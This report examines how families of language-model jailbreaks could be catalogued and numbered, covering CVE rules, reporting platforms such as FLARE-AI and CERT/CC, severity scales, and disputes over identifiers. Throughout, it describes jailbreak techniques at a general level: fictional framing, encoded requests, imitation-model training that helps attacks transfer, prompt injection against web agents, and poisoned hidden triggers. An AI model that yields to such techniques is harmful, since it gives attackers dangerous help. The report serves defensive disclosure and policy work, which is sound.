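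A partial fix can be a real improvement. If a developer reduced a jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 2%, 10,000 attempts would produce about 200 successes instead of 4,000. But someone who tried 50 times would still have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether the jailbreak counts as fixed depends on how much harm one success could do, since the output could be anything from an embarrassing joke to instructions for a weapon.

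When a fix is incomplete, the CVE rules let a CNA either treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with a new CVE ID or keep using the old ID. For a jailbreak family, keeping the old ID seems more sensible, because the attacks that still work use the same idea. Assigning a new ID after each partial fix would spread the history of one jailbreak over several records.

Researchers use very different thresholds, so the same model can look safe in one study and unsafe in another. *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 1,315 panel-confirmed harmful answers from the same model, even though the model resisted 89% of attacks from the most successful attack family.

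These results are compatible because an attack family that succeeds 11% of the time is far below the leaderboard's 75% threshold but can still produce hundreds of harmful answers if a tester makes enough attempts. The red-team study also found that successful attacks usually worked within the first one or two steps, so they take little effort to attempt. Listing Opus 4.8 as "unaffected" would fairly summarize the first study but seriously misrepresent the second.

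There is no generally accepted threshold for calling a model "affected" or "fixed". The CVE rules do not set one, and the thresholds used in research were chosen for particular experiments. A record can partly avoid the problem by giving the number of attempts and successes, so that readers can decide what success rate they can tolerate.

### How well jailbreaks transfer between models

The evidence suggests that predicting one model's results from another's is useful for deciding what to test but too unreliable to replace the tests. Reliable predictions would make testing much easier because a vendor could test one model out of three, or a coordinator could test one chatbot out of eight.

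*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Of these, 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 215 (6.7%) worked at most one time in ten on every model. The other 2,846 (almost 89%) could not be described as consistently working or consistently failing across all twelve models. Some of these may have had similar, middling success rates on every model, so the figure does not show that success rates differed sharply between models for 89% of the prompts.

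The same study found that jailbreaks that work reliably on one model carry over more often to models built from the same base than to models built from a different one. This supports the idea that derivatives of an open-weight model could share a record. However, as the title indicates, even identical training does not guarantee that two models have the same weak points. If a jailbreak works on the original model, a cataloguer has good reason to suspect that its derivatives are vulnerable, but not to mark them all as affected.

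These results concern individual prompts, and a family contains many. If one librarian story fails on a model but another succeeds, the family still works on that model. A family's "affected" status should therefore be more stable across models than any single prompt's. Its "unaffected" status should be less stable, because a tester would need evidence that all the likely prompts fail.

Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it is strong against the model where it was discovered and if the two models represent text similarly internally. A jailbreak that works nearly every time on one chatbot therefore deserves prompt testing on others, while one that barely works is a poor guide to them. Outsiders can measure a jailbreak's strength against a hosted chatbot, but they generally can't measure how similar the chatbot's internal representations are to another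 model's.

The researchers also trained a source model to imitate a target model, using only the target's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks developed on the imitation then transferred better to the target. So a low transfer rate in an ordinary test may not hold against an attacker who trains an imitation first, and a vendor cannot prevent the imitation simply by refusing harmful requests.

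Attacks can also transfer much better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. The clearest figures come from prompt injections against web agents, which are models that browse and act on websites for a user. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often an injection that worked against one model on a task also worked against another model on the same task. Injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, with rates of 90% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 88.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time.

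The TRAP study's explanation is that an attack strong enough to defeat the most robust model will usually defeat weaker ones too, while many attacks that defeat a weak model fail against a strong one. If jailbreaks behave similarly, a coordinator with limited time could learn most from a success on the most resistant chatbot. But even at 82.5%, the prediction would be wrong in more than one case in six. The study also tested attacks on agents in 2025, and the models have since changed.

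### Whether updates keep jailbreaks out

*JailMeter* reran eleven published methods on twelve models, four from the Llama series and eight from the GPT series, and found that success rates fell overall in newer models, a trend that was especially clear within a single series. However, larger models are better at following elaborate prompts, so they can be more susceptible once a jailbreak gets past their safety training.

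An overall improvement can hide a decline in one area. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 and found that, under expert guidance, the number of universal jailbreaks fell from ten to zero in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four areas of misuse. A status of "fixed in 4.5" would have been accurate only for biology. A record might therefore need to state the subject of the test requests, even though a jailbreak's family does not depend on that subject.

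The red-team study of Anthropic's models found changes in both directions between versions. It counted 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, even though it tested Fable 5.1 with half as many attack families. These are totals, not success rates, so they do not show that the newer model was exactly twice as vulnerable, but they are a strong reason not to assume that Fable 5.1 inherited all of Fable 5's resistance.

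Comparisons between test reports need similar care. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from text systems by 19.8 percentage points. In version 1.0, the rise was only 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as direct evidence of safer models, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judging methods. Results also varied within version 1.0. The rise was 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B but averaged about 21 points for the smaller group of more accessible systems, a figure the researchers call preliminary.

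It is less clear how often a particular jailbreak stops working and later returns. To measure this, researchers would have to rerun the same prompts on every version, including those released after a fix. The Grok comparison counts the universal jailbreaks found on each version, and the Anthropic study counts harmful answers. Totals like these can rise because old jailbreaks return, new ones appear, or both.

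Whichever of these happened, a version range can mislead. An entry that lists "all versions before 5.1" as affected implies that version 5.1 and all later versions are safe. The red-team study describes relying on the previous release's assessment, even after a minor upgrade, as "not safe practice", and recommends treating each evaluation as valid for only one version and one category of harm. Following that advice, a cataloguer would list the newest version of each of the 24 models in the example as "unknown" until someone had tested it.

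## What would a record for a jailbreak family contain, and who would keep it?

A record for a jailbreak family would need a permanent number, a description too general to use as instructions, dated test results that other people can check, and space for vendors to reply. Researchers have proposed most of these parts since 2024, but mainly for reports of single flaws, and none of the main proposals includes a number for a family. No existing organisation does all the work such a record would require, although CERT/CC and AVID could share much of it.

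### From vulnerabilities to flaws

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed Common Flaws and Exposures, a counterpart to CVE for machine-learning models. It replaces "vulnerability" with "flaw", which they define as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Someone reporting a jailbreak would have to show that the model did something its developer had said it should not do. They would not have to show harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, a condition in the CVE rules that most jailbreaks fail.

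The developer would describe this in an extended model card, a document that accompanies a model. The card's "intent" states what the model is for, with measurable targets where possible. Its "scope" lists limits and known problems, including those the developer cannot or will not fix within a year. So the same jailbreak could be a flaw in a homework helper for children but not in an unprotected model that other companies are meant to build on. A card can also cover a whole system. For example, the card for a language model might list hate speech as a possible output, while the card for the chatbot built around it includes a promise that a filter blocks it.

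Under this definition, a jailbreak family cannot be a flaw on its own, because there is no single card to compare it with. A family record would need to cite the relevant card or policy for each product it lists. The definition also makes it easy for developers to exclude jailbreaks. A company could list role-play as a known limitation and reject every report about it, or argue that a role-play jailbreak is no longer "unexpected" after years of published research.

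Cattell and colleagues try to limit the vendor's control over what counts as a flaw. The reporter submits sample inputs and outputs, and the vendor checks whether they support the claim and whether the behaviour violates the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the vendor's confidential data, for instance to see whether the reporter had chosen unrepresentative samples. This matters most for hosted models, where the vendor may be the only party able to verify the flaw.

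They also want the system to keep the samples from accepted reports and rerun them periodically, since a fix in one version of a model may not last into the next. The reruns would also show how often jailbreaks that have stopped working start working again. The keeper of a family's record would need a varied set of samples, and would have to store them privately because together they would be a collection of working jailbreaks.

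### A standard report

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), Longpre, Appel and more than thirty co-authors describe a standard AI Flaw Report they developed. It lists the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policies it violates, along with tags to help vendors set priorities. For flaws in a model's outputs, they recommend including statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the unwanted output. Those figures would have made CERT/CC's note on Inception, VU#667211, much easier to check.

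Because flaws often affect several systems, Longpre and Appel also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including developers, hosting services and the makers of apps built on the model. The center would decide how long to wait before telling the public.

No such centre existed when *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms ranged from 7 fields, on one that OpenAI uses for security bugs, to 53, on the MITRE ATLAS form. Someone who had found a jailbreak affecting several companies might have to fill in a different form for each. Only three of the twelve accepted anonymous reports.

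Longer forms did not always collect the most useful information. AI developers told the researchers that they needed to know the model, its version, how the user had accessed it and the user's location. Claude, for example, has several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, which affects how urgently a vendor needs to respond.

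### What FLARE-AI collects

FLARE-AI, an open-source website, is the group's attempt at a form that all these organisations could accept. Its definition of a flaw resembles the second part of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. The CVE wording mentions only security policy, but FLARE-AI's covers violations of any policy on "safety, security, or other undesirable effects", so an ordinary jailbreak easily qualifies as a flaw.

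The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last stops the report and directs the user to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions the user sees next. A researcher reporting a new jailbreak would usually answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, and would presumably get the version of the form for vulnerabilities.

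Longpre and colleagues list six required fields:

- an identifier for the reporter;
- the AI system;
- the classification of the flaw;
- a description;
- the categories of impact;
- the date and time.

The full form has up to 30 fields. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it occurs, the policy it violates, the people it affects, evidence files and whether it is already public. A reporter can also give a session identifier, which lets the vendor find the conversation in its logs. The form has separate fields for severity to individuals and to society, since a problem that seems minor to one user, such as subtle misinformation, may be serious when it affects millions.

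Much of what a jailbreak record needs is therefore optional. A report could meet the minimum by describing a jailbreak of a named chatbot without including how often it worked. The researchers accepted this trade-off after consulting 49 experts. People who report flaws wanted a short form and warned that a long one would put others off, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail.

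Their sample report shows why someone would still have to check what reporters submit. It describes an attack that extracts part of a model's internal weights through OpenAI's programming interface. The title and system field list GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description gives results for two other models, ada and babbage. The report also classifies the attack as having caused real-world harm, although the reporter found it through testing. A catalogue that copied these fields automatically would list GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected model and omit ada and babbage.

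FLARE-AI gives each report its own identifier, but none of the fields in the paper links a report to a jailbreak family. Security researchers who tried early versions worried that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that detects similar meanings as well as exact copies. Such software could suggest matches, but it may group texts by writing style instead of technique. Other researchers were unsure whether to select every affected model or just indicate that a flaw was widespread. A family number would let them report only the models they had tested and still connect their results to other reports on the same family.

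### From a form to CERT/CC

FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable file and can convert it to the formats that CERT/CC, AVID and others use. This saves retyping, but each organisation still applies its own criteria for accepting reports. For example, a jailbreak report with all the fields for a CVE record would still have to meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the website on 1 July and described it as a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the website can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform. CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review these reports and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange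 it with the affected companies.

Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and works on threat analysis at the university, said CERT/CC could then issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes. A pure jailbreak seems much more likely to get a note than a CVE ID, given CERT/CC's past practice and the limits of the CVE rules.

FLARE-AI does not store reports by default. Users can download a report and decide who receives it, so attackers have no central collection of unfixed jailbreaks to steal. For the same reason, FLARE-AI can supply reports to a catalogue but cannot serve as one.

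### Anthropic's severity scale

A record might also need to indicate how much harm a jailbreak could do. This became a practical question in mid-2026, when the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the suspension to an alleged jailbreak that helped with a narrow range of cyberattacks. Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was.

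Anthropic has since made Fable 5 available again worldwide and published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores for four qualities, or "axes".

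| Axis | What it measures | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Highest if the output matches or greatly speeds up expert work, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Zero if it works on only one software vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
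| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Highest if it is public, zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. That level can go up, for example because no fix is likely soon or because one particular output is dangerous enough by itself, but it can't go down.

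Getting past a safeguard is not always serious. Fable 5's filters deliberately block some low-risk and even harmless security requests, to reduce the chance of letting a dangerous one through. If a jailbreak gets an answer to one of those requests, but any free scanner would have given the same answer, the filter has failed but the jailbreak is CJS-0. A record should therefore keep test results separate from severity.

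Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to show how a jailbreak's severity changes over time. Jailbreaking a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find it then. Jailbreaking a model to find the same flaw today would be rated CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the level would be impossible to interpret unless the record also gave the date and the tools that the assessor used for comparison.

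Severity can also rise over time. A technique scores zero for discoverability while it is confidential and gets the full score once it is public, so a catalogue that described a jailbreak in too much detail could make it more severe. Severity could fall if another company released a model that gave the same help without a jailbreak, because the capability gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 would shrink even though Fable 5's safeguards had not improved.

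The scale is more useful for rating a particular jailbreak on a particular model than for rating a family. A fictional scenario might get a weak model to write a simple script and a strong model to find flaws that no other tool can find. Both jailbreaks belong to one family but differ greatly in capability gain. The draft also covers only cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that helped with a chemical weapon would need another scale.

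Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft, but they object to companies scoring jailbreaks of their own products, often by rules that outsiders cannot see. A company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to give a low score. They would prefer an independent expert to hear appeals and the company to publish how often it overrules the expert.

### An illustrative record

The record below illustrates how these proposals could fit together for fictional framing, the family that includes asking for a forbidden answer as part of a story. The family number, products, test results and vendor statements are invented, but the ATLAS and CERT/CC identifiers are real.

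| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Family number | JF-0007 |
| Name | Fictional framing |
| Description | The user places a forbidden request inside an invented scene, so that the answer appears to be part of the fiction |
| Includes | Stories and plays in any language; scenes within scenes |
| Does not include | Personas for the model, or false claims about the user, which have their own numbers |
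| Vendor statements | Vendor A, 12 June 2026: does not consider this a vulnerability, but has changed version 2.1 to reduce it. Vendor B: notified 6 March 2026, no reply |
| Severity | CJS-2 for one jailbreak of Model A 2.0, assessed 3 March 2026 against the public tools of that date |
| Related records | ATLAS AML.T0054; CERT/CC VU#667211, for Inception; AVID report numbers for individual tests |
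| Restricted evidence | Full prompts and answers, for affected vendors and approved testers |
| Last revised | 12 June 2026 |

The products would go in a separate list that grows as testers add results. In this example, each test uses 150 different cybersecurity requests, with one attempt at each, and a person confirms every success.

| Product | Where tested | Date | Successes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
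| Model A 2.0 | Programming interface | 3 March 2026 | 18 of 150 | Affected |
| Model A 2.0 | Chat app, with a filter | 3 March 2026 | 0 of 150 | No success found |
| Model A 2.1 | Programming interface | 10 June 2026 | 3 of 150 | Affected |
| Model A 2.1 | Chat app, with a filter | Not tested | None | Unknown |
| Model B 5 | Chat app | Not tested | None | Unknown |

The success rate on Vendor A's programming interface fell from 12% to 2% between versions. Vendor A could fairly claim an improvement, but a customer could see that the jailbreak still works occasionally. The chat app's result for version 2.0 does not carry over to version 2.1, because the vendor might have changed the filter as well as the model. "No success found" is more accurate than "not affected" because there were only 150 attempts.

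The record has separate fields for the vendor's opinion and the product's status. This prevents the opinion from determining the status, which happened with DeepSeek in VU#667211. Vendor A can deny that fictional framing is a vulnerability while its product is still listed as "affected".

As with 0DIN's disclosures, keeping the prompts private would make it harder for outside researchers to recognise duplicates. They would also have to trust the keeper's results. Approved testers could check for duplicates and repeat some of the tests. The public description states what the family includes and excludes, which would still be enough to classify most new reports by family.

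Regular testing would be the most expensive part, and the keeper might need the vendors' permission to do it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel recommend that companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow reasonable rules. Without such a promise, independent testers might avoid the products that most need testing.

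### Existing organisations

The CVE program has the best-known identifiers, but its rules require an affected product and probably exclude most jailbreaks. It also has little spare capacity. At its July 2026 forum, participants said the growing number of reports was adding to the work of checking flaws and assigning CVE IDs. Jailbreak families would add a category that the organizations assigning those IDs (CNAs) do not agree on.

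CERT/CC is better suited to handling a jailbreak before it becomes public. As VU#667211 showed, it can notify competing companies and publish without their agreement, and it now receives reports from FLARE-AI. But its jailbreak notes lack version numbers and test results. To maintain a record like the one above, CERT/CC would have to test products repeatedly or regularly get test results from someone else.

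The reporting route to the US government is also changing. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA set 17 September 2026 as the launch date for its own platform, VINCE-NT, and will require all reports to CISA to go through it after 17 November. People can still contact CERT/CC through the older VINCE portal, but CISA might not act on a jailbreak report that FLARE-AI sent only there.

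AVID's structure is the most suitable because it can link a recurring failure to any number of separate test reports. However, AVID would first have to resume adding vulnerability records, which it stopped doing in 2026. It is also less able to handle unpublished jailbreaks. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that it had no coordinated disclosure process and no way for vendors to respond, and Longpre and colleagues found that it still had no process for sharing reports with affected companies.

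AVID and CERT/CC could divide the work. CERT/CC would receive new jailbreaks, notify vendors and collect their statements. After publication, AVID would assign the family number and add test results as they arrived. Dividing the work would require less change than asking either to do everything, but they would need money for testing and would have to agree on who corrects the record when a vendor disputes it.

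### An industry body or a new clearinghouse

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it has arranged an agreement that lets members share information about jailbreaks. Members could exchange full prompts and details of their defences, which they would be unlikely to give a public database. But the public does not know how much they use the agreement, and a private exchange would not help a shop that had built an assistant on one of their models. The forum would be more useful as a source of evidence than as the keeper of the records, since its members would be judging their own products if it kept them.

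Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse in August 2026. It would have four functions:

- accept reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are;
- grade each jailbreak by a common standard, with help from outside specialists;
- notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and allow a limited period for fixes before publication;
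- credit and pay the researchers, and publish statistics on how often each model is jailbroken, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

This goes further than CERT/CC's current work, especially in grading and payment. The statistics would also make it harder for a company to quietly ignore reports. But the essay does not propose identifying numbers for jailbreak families. If the clearinghouse published only totals for each model, readers could see that one chatbot had twenty jailbreaks and another had ten, but not whether most of them relied on the same idea.

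The AI companies would pay for the bounties, which could create a conflict of interest. The clearinghouse would need rules to stop a company from withdrawing its money over a grade it disliked. It would also have to protect the full prompts it received. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

Existing contracts are a more immediate problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. A researcher who found a jailbreak through one of these programmes might therefore be unable to report it to a clearinghouse, or even to another company whose model had the same weakness.

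Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these agreements to allow reports to governments and other affected companies, and general descriptions of a jailbreak once it is fixed or a reasonable time has passed. Anthropic's unpaid reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already allows something similar. It has no non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may tell other vendors and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. These terms are open enough for a public family record, and they suggest that companies can accept jailbreak reports without permanent secrecy.

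### Plans in Washington

Recent federal initiatives call for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery, checking and repair of vulnerabilities, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The university expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to be part of the reporting chain. Its description does not make clear whether the clearinghouse would accept jailbreaks or mainly handle ordinary software flaws.

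Members of Congress have made more specific proposals. In their Secure AI Act, Senators Warner and Tillis proposed expanding the CVE program and NVD to cover AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A separate bill would have directed NIST to update NVD and support voluntary reporting of AI incidents. Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) reported that the House Science Committee approved it in September 2024. In April 2026, the office of Rep. Deborah Ross (2026) was still promoting a bill of the same name, with new definitions and processes for NVD.

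Ross and two other representatives introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) on 18 June 2026. Under the bill, NIST would either create a national database of AI flaws or modify an existing one. In *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, Ross's office compares the planned reporting processes to those of NVD. The House Science Committee has approved the bill unanimously, but the full House and the Senate would still have to pass it before it could become law.

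The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines an AI flaw in almost the same terms as FLARE-AI. It adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or actual harm, so a jailbreak that only researchers had used could qualify. Reporting would be voluntary. NIST would work with companies, academics and others to agree on definitions, ways to measure severity, criteria for including flaws in the database and rules for making them public. NIST would have three years to report to Congress.

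NIST could choose a university, a research institution or a group of them to run the database, such as Carnegie Mellon, where CERT/CC is based. Under the bill, NIST would also consider whether the database would work with existing systems. But the bill does not require an identifier for each flaw or family of flaws. A national database could therefore end up like AVID's current collection, with many separate reports of the same jailbreak and no shared number to connect them.

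## Should jailbreak families get CVE-style identifiers?

NVIDIA made the most direct case against numbering jailbreaks in September 2025, when it argued that CVE IDs should go to the software around AI models and almost never to the models themselves. People who favour identifiers have mostly argued for other things, such as better reporting channels or a broader CVE program, so the case for numbering jailbreak families is spread across several proposals. Some of the benefits they expect already exist without family numbers, and others have not been tested.

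### NVIDIA's two questions

NVIDIA sorts proposed CVE IDs for models into three groups. The first covers bugs in the software that loads or serves a model. The second covers tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply-chain checks. The third covers statistical behaviours, such as memorising training data or failing under hostile inputs, and jailbreaks belong in this group.

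The company then asks two questions about any proposed CVE ID for a model:

1. Has the model failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem unique to this model, so that a CVE ID would help users identify and fix it, or would the ID only restate a class of attacks that works on all models?

NVIDIA almost never sees a jailbreak as a failure, because a jailbroken model does the same kind of inference, the calculation that turns an input into an output, as a model answering a harmless question. It also argues that an identifier for one model would almost never give users anything to act on, because anyone with unrestricted access to a model can attack it in these ways.

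The exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned, for example by planting training samples that create a hidden trigger. People can identify and avoid that particular set of weights, so a CVE-style identifier could help, although NVIDIA would often prefer to check where the data came from.

This exception weakens the argument about normal inference. A poisoned model also applies its parameters exactly as trained, so that alone can't rule out a vulnerability. The poisoned model is faulty because it behaves in a way its developer did not intend, and the same is true of a model that answers a question its developer trained it to refuse.

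### Does the database analogy hold?

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, an attack on websites that use a database. Suppose a shop's website inserts customers' text directly into a database query. An attacker can add a condition that turns the query into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a password begins with "a". The site never displays the password, but the page loads differently depending on the answer, so the attacker can work out the password one question at a time. The database runs every query correctly, so the fault lies with the website for passing on the attacker's text unchecked.

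The CVE analogy works well for a model with no safety training behind a filter. Someone who gets past the filter has found a weakness in the filter, because the model was never trained to refuse.

It works less well when the developer trained the model to refuse. A database administrator can bar an account from reading the payroll table. If that account could still read it by phrasing the query oddly, people would blame the database, not the website. A model that refuses a request in plain English but grants it in code has failed in much the same way, by its developer's own standard.

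The remedies also differ. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the customer's text separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data. Even if they had one, a user could still encode a forbidden question and ask it directly.

Under the first question, however, the failure must also violate a security property, and a plain jailbreak exposes nobody's data. NVIDIA may therefore be right that most jailbreaks don't merit CVE IDs, but the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability is a better reason than the one NVIDIA gives.

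With a hosted chatbot, it is often impossible to tell which layer failed. Anthropic protects Claude Fable 5 with safety training, classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls and monitoring after the fact. A customer who gets a forbidden answer cannot see how each of these responded. NVIDIA would assign any CVE ID to the application around the model. For Fable 5 that would move the number from the model to the product, which is how customers know it anyway. (The CVE rule on imperfect detection might still exclude it.)

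### If every model has the weakness

The answer to NVIDIA's second question depends on how much models differ. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that testers could jailbreak every frontier model, but that the effort varied widely. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

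Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, later tested four leading models under identical conditions. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that it combined publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model, then counted those that passed its 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Approximate cost of finding one |
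|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The zeros apply only to this set of attacks, which FAR.AI describes as basic. Five days after the results came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

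So NVIDIA is right that models in general are open to jailbreaks, but wrong to infer that information about a particular model is useless. A company choosing between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 would want to see this table. The CVE program also doesn't require a flaw to be unique to one product. Heartbleed's shared number was useful because the flaw affected products from dozens of suppliers.

But FAR.AI compared four models without numbering anything, and its totals are enough to show which are weaker, so the table doesn't prove that jailbreak families need numbers. A family number would help with a narrower question, such as whether a technique that worked on Grok 4.5 also works on a model FAR.AI did not test.

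### Numbers without patches

NVIDIA also objects that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", and jailbreaks often have no complete fix. Under the program's rules, however, a CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix exists. The objection is more convincing as a warning about how people react to CVE IDs. Spring and colleagues pointed out that many organisations require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE ID. A jailbreak family could stay on those organisations' lists for years.

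Zafran expects that some AI flaws will never receive a vendor patch and recommends controls that customers can add themselves, such as restricting which tools a model may use, checking its inputs and outputs, and watching for abuse. In Anthropic's draft severity scale, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to rate a jailbreak higher. An unfixable jailbreak may therefore need tracking more than a fixable one. An identifier issued outside the CVE program would allow this tracking without triggering rules about patching deadlines.

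### Would the records multiply?

The CVE program already has trouble with volume. By 18 September, CNAs had published more than 67,000 CVE records in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). One forecast put the year's total at 96,000, well above the roughly 70,000 that Jerry Gamblin had predicted.

Numbering individual jailbreaks would make this much worse. FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone produced 697 universal jailbreaks (448 + 249), though some may be the same attack succeeding on both models. Yet FAR.AI built all of its attacks from a taxonomy of just over 60 techniques. If each technique had a number, a tester could describe any of the 697 jailbreaks by citing a few technique numbers.

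The objection is weaker against numbering families. Giving each of 20 families a separate record for each of 24 models would create 480 records, or 0.5% of the forecast total for 2026. Keeping the records accurate would be a bigger burden than their number. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in September CISA published a framework for improving CVE data, and that one of its proposed measures is how often a record needs correcting after publication. Jailbreak records would probably do badly on that measure, since any model update could put them out of date.

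### Blame and liability

A vendor could reasonably complain that an identifier attached to its product makes a weakness shared by the whole industry look like its own mistake. Comparing vendors by their number of identifiers would be even more unfair, because a model that many people test collects more entries than one that nobody tests. A record that covers several vendors reduces the problem by listing untested products as "unknown". Tests that put the same effort into every model, as FAR.AI's did, reduce it further.

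Lawyers may worry more about liability than reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company that fears this has a reason not to acknowledge a jailbreak report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe one report that received only an automated reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, and included redacted answers in which the model gave clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. Fear of liability may not have been the cause, as they also mention understaffed safety teams and disorganisation as possible explanations. An identifier from an independent body would at least show that someone had reported the problem, whether or not the company replied. But it might also make a company worried about liability less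 willing to confirm anything.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google objects to paying for jailbreak reports. It does not appear to have taken a public position on numbering jailbreaks, but its reasons for not paying are relevant to that question too. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, apparently from 2024, reviews the first year of Google's programme to reward people who find bugs in generative AI products. Google had received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. It had excluded jailbreaks from the programme for three reasons.

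The first was that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Even so, people outside the session can suffer the worst effects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks.

Assessing that impact may also become easier. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google helped found, has drafted a rating system for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system rates jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four qualities, much the same ones as in Anthropic's draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then. Tom's Hardware mentions no plan to number the jailbreaks, so two companies that agreed on a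 rating would still need another way to confirm that they were rating the same jailbreak.

Google's second reason was that it pays only the first person to report a bug, and it struggled to write rules for deciding when two jailbreaks are duplicates. Catalogue maintainers face the same difficulty, but their mistakes matter less because no reward depends on the decision. They can list both reports under one family number and separate them later if necessary.

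The third reason was that any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and preventing all of them may be impossible. Infinitely many prompts could still rely on a manageable number of ideas, so this is a better argument against numbering prompts than against numbering families. But if complete prevention is impossible, some family records would never close.

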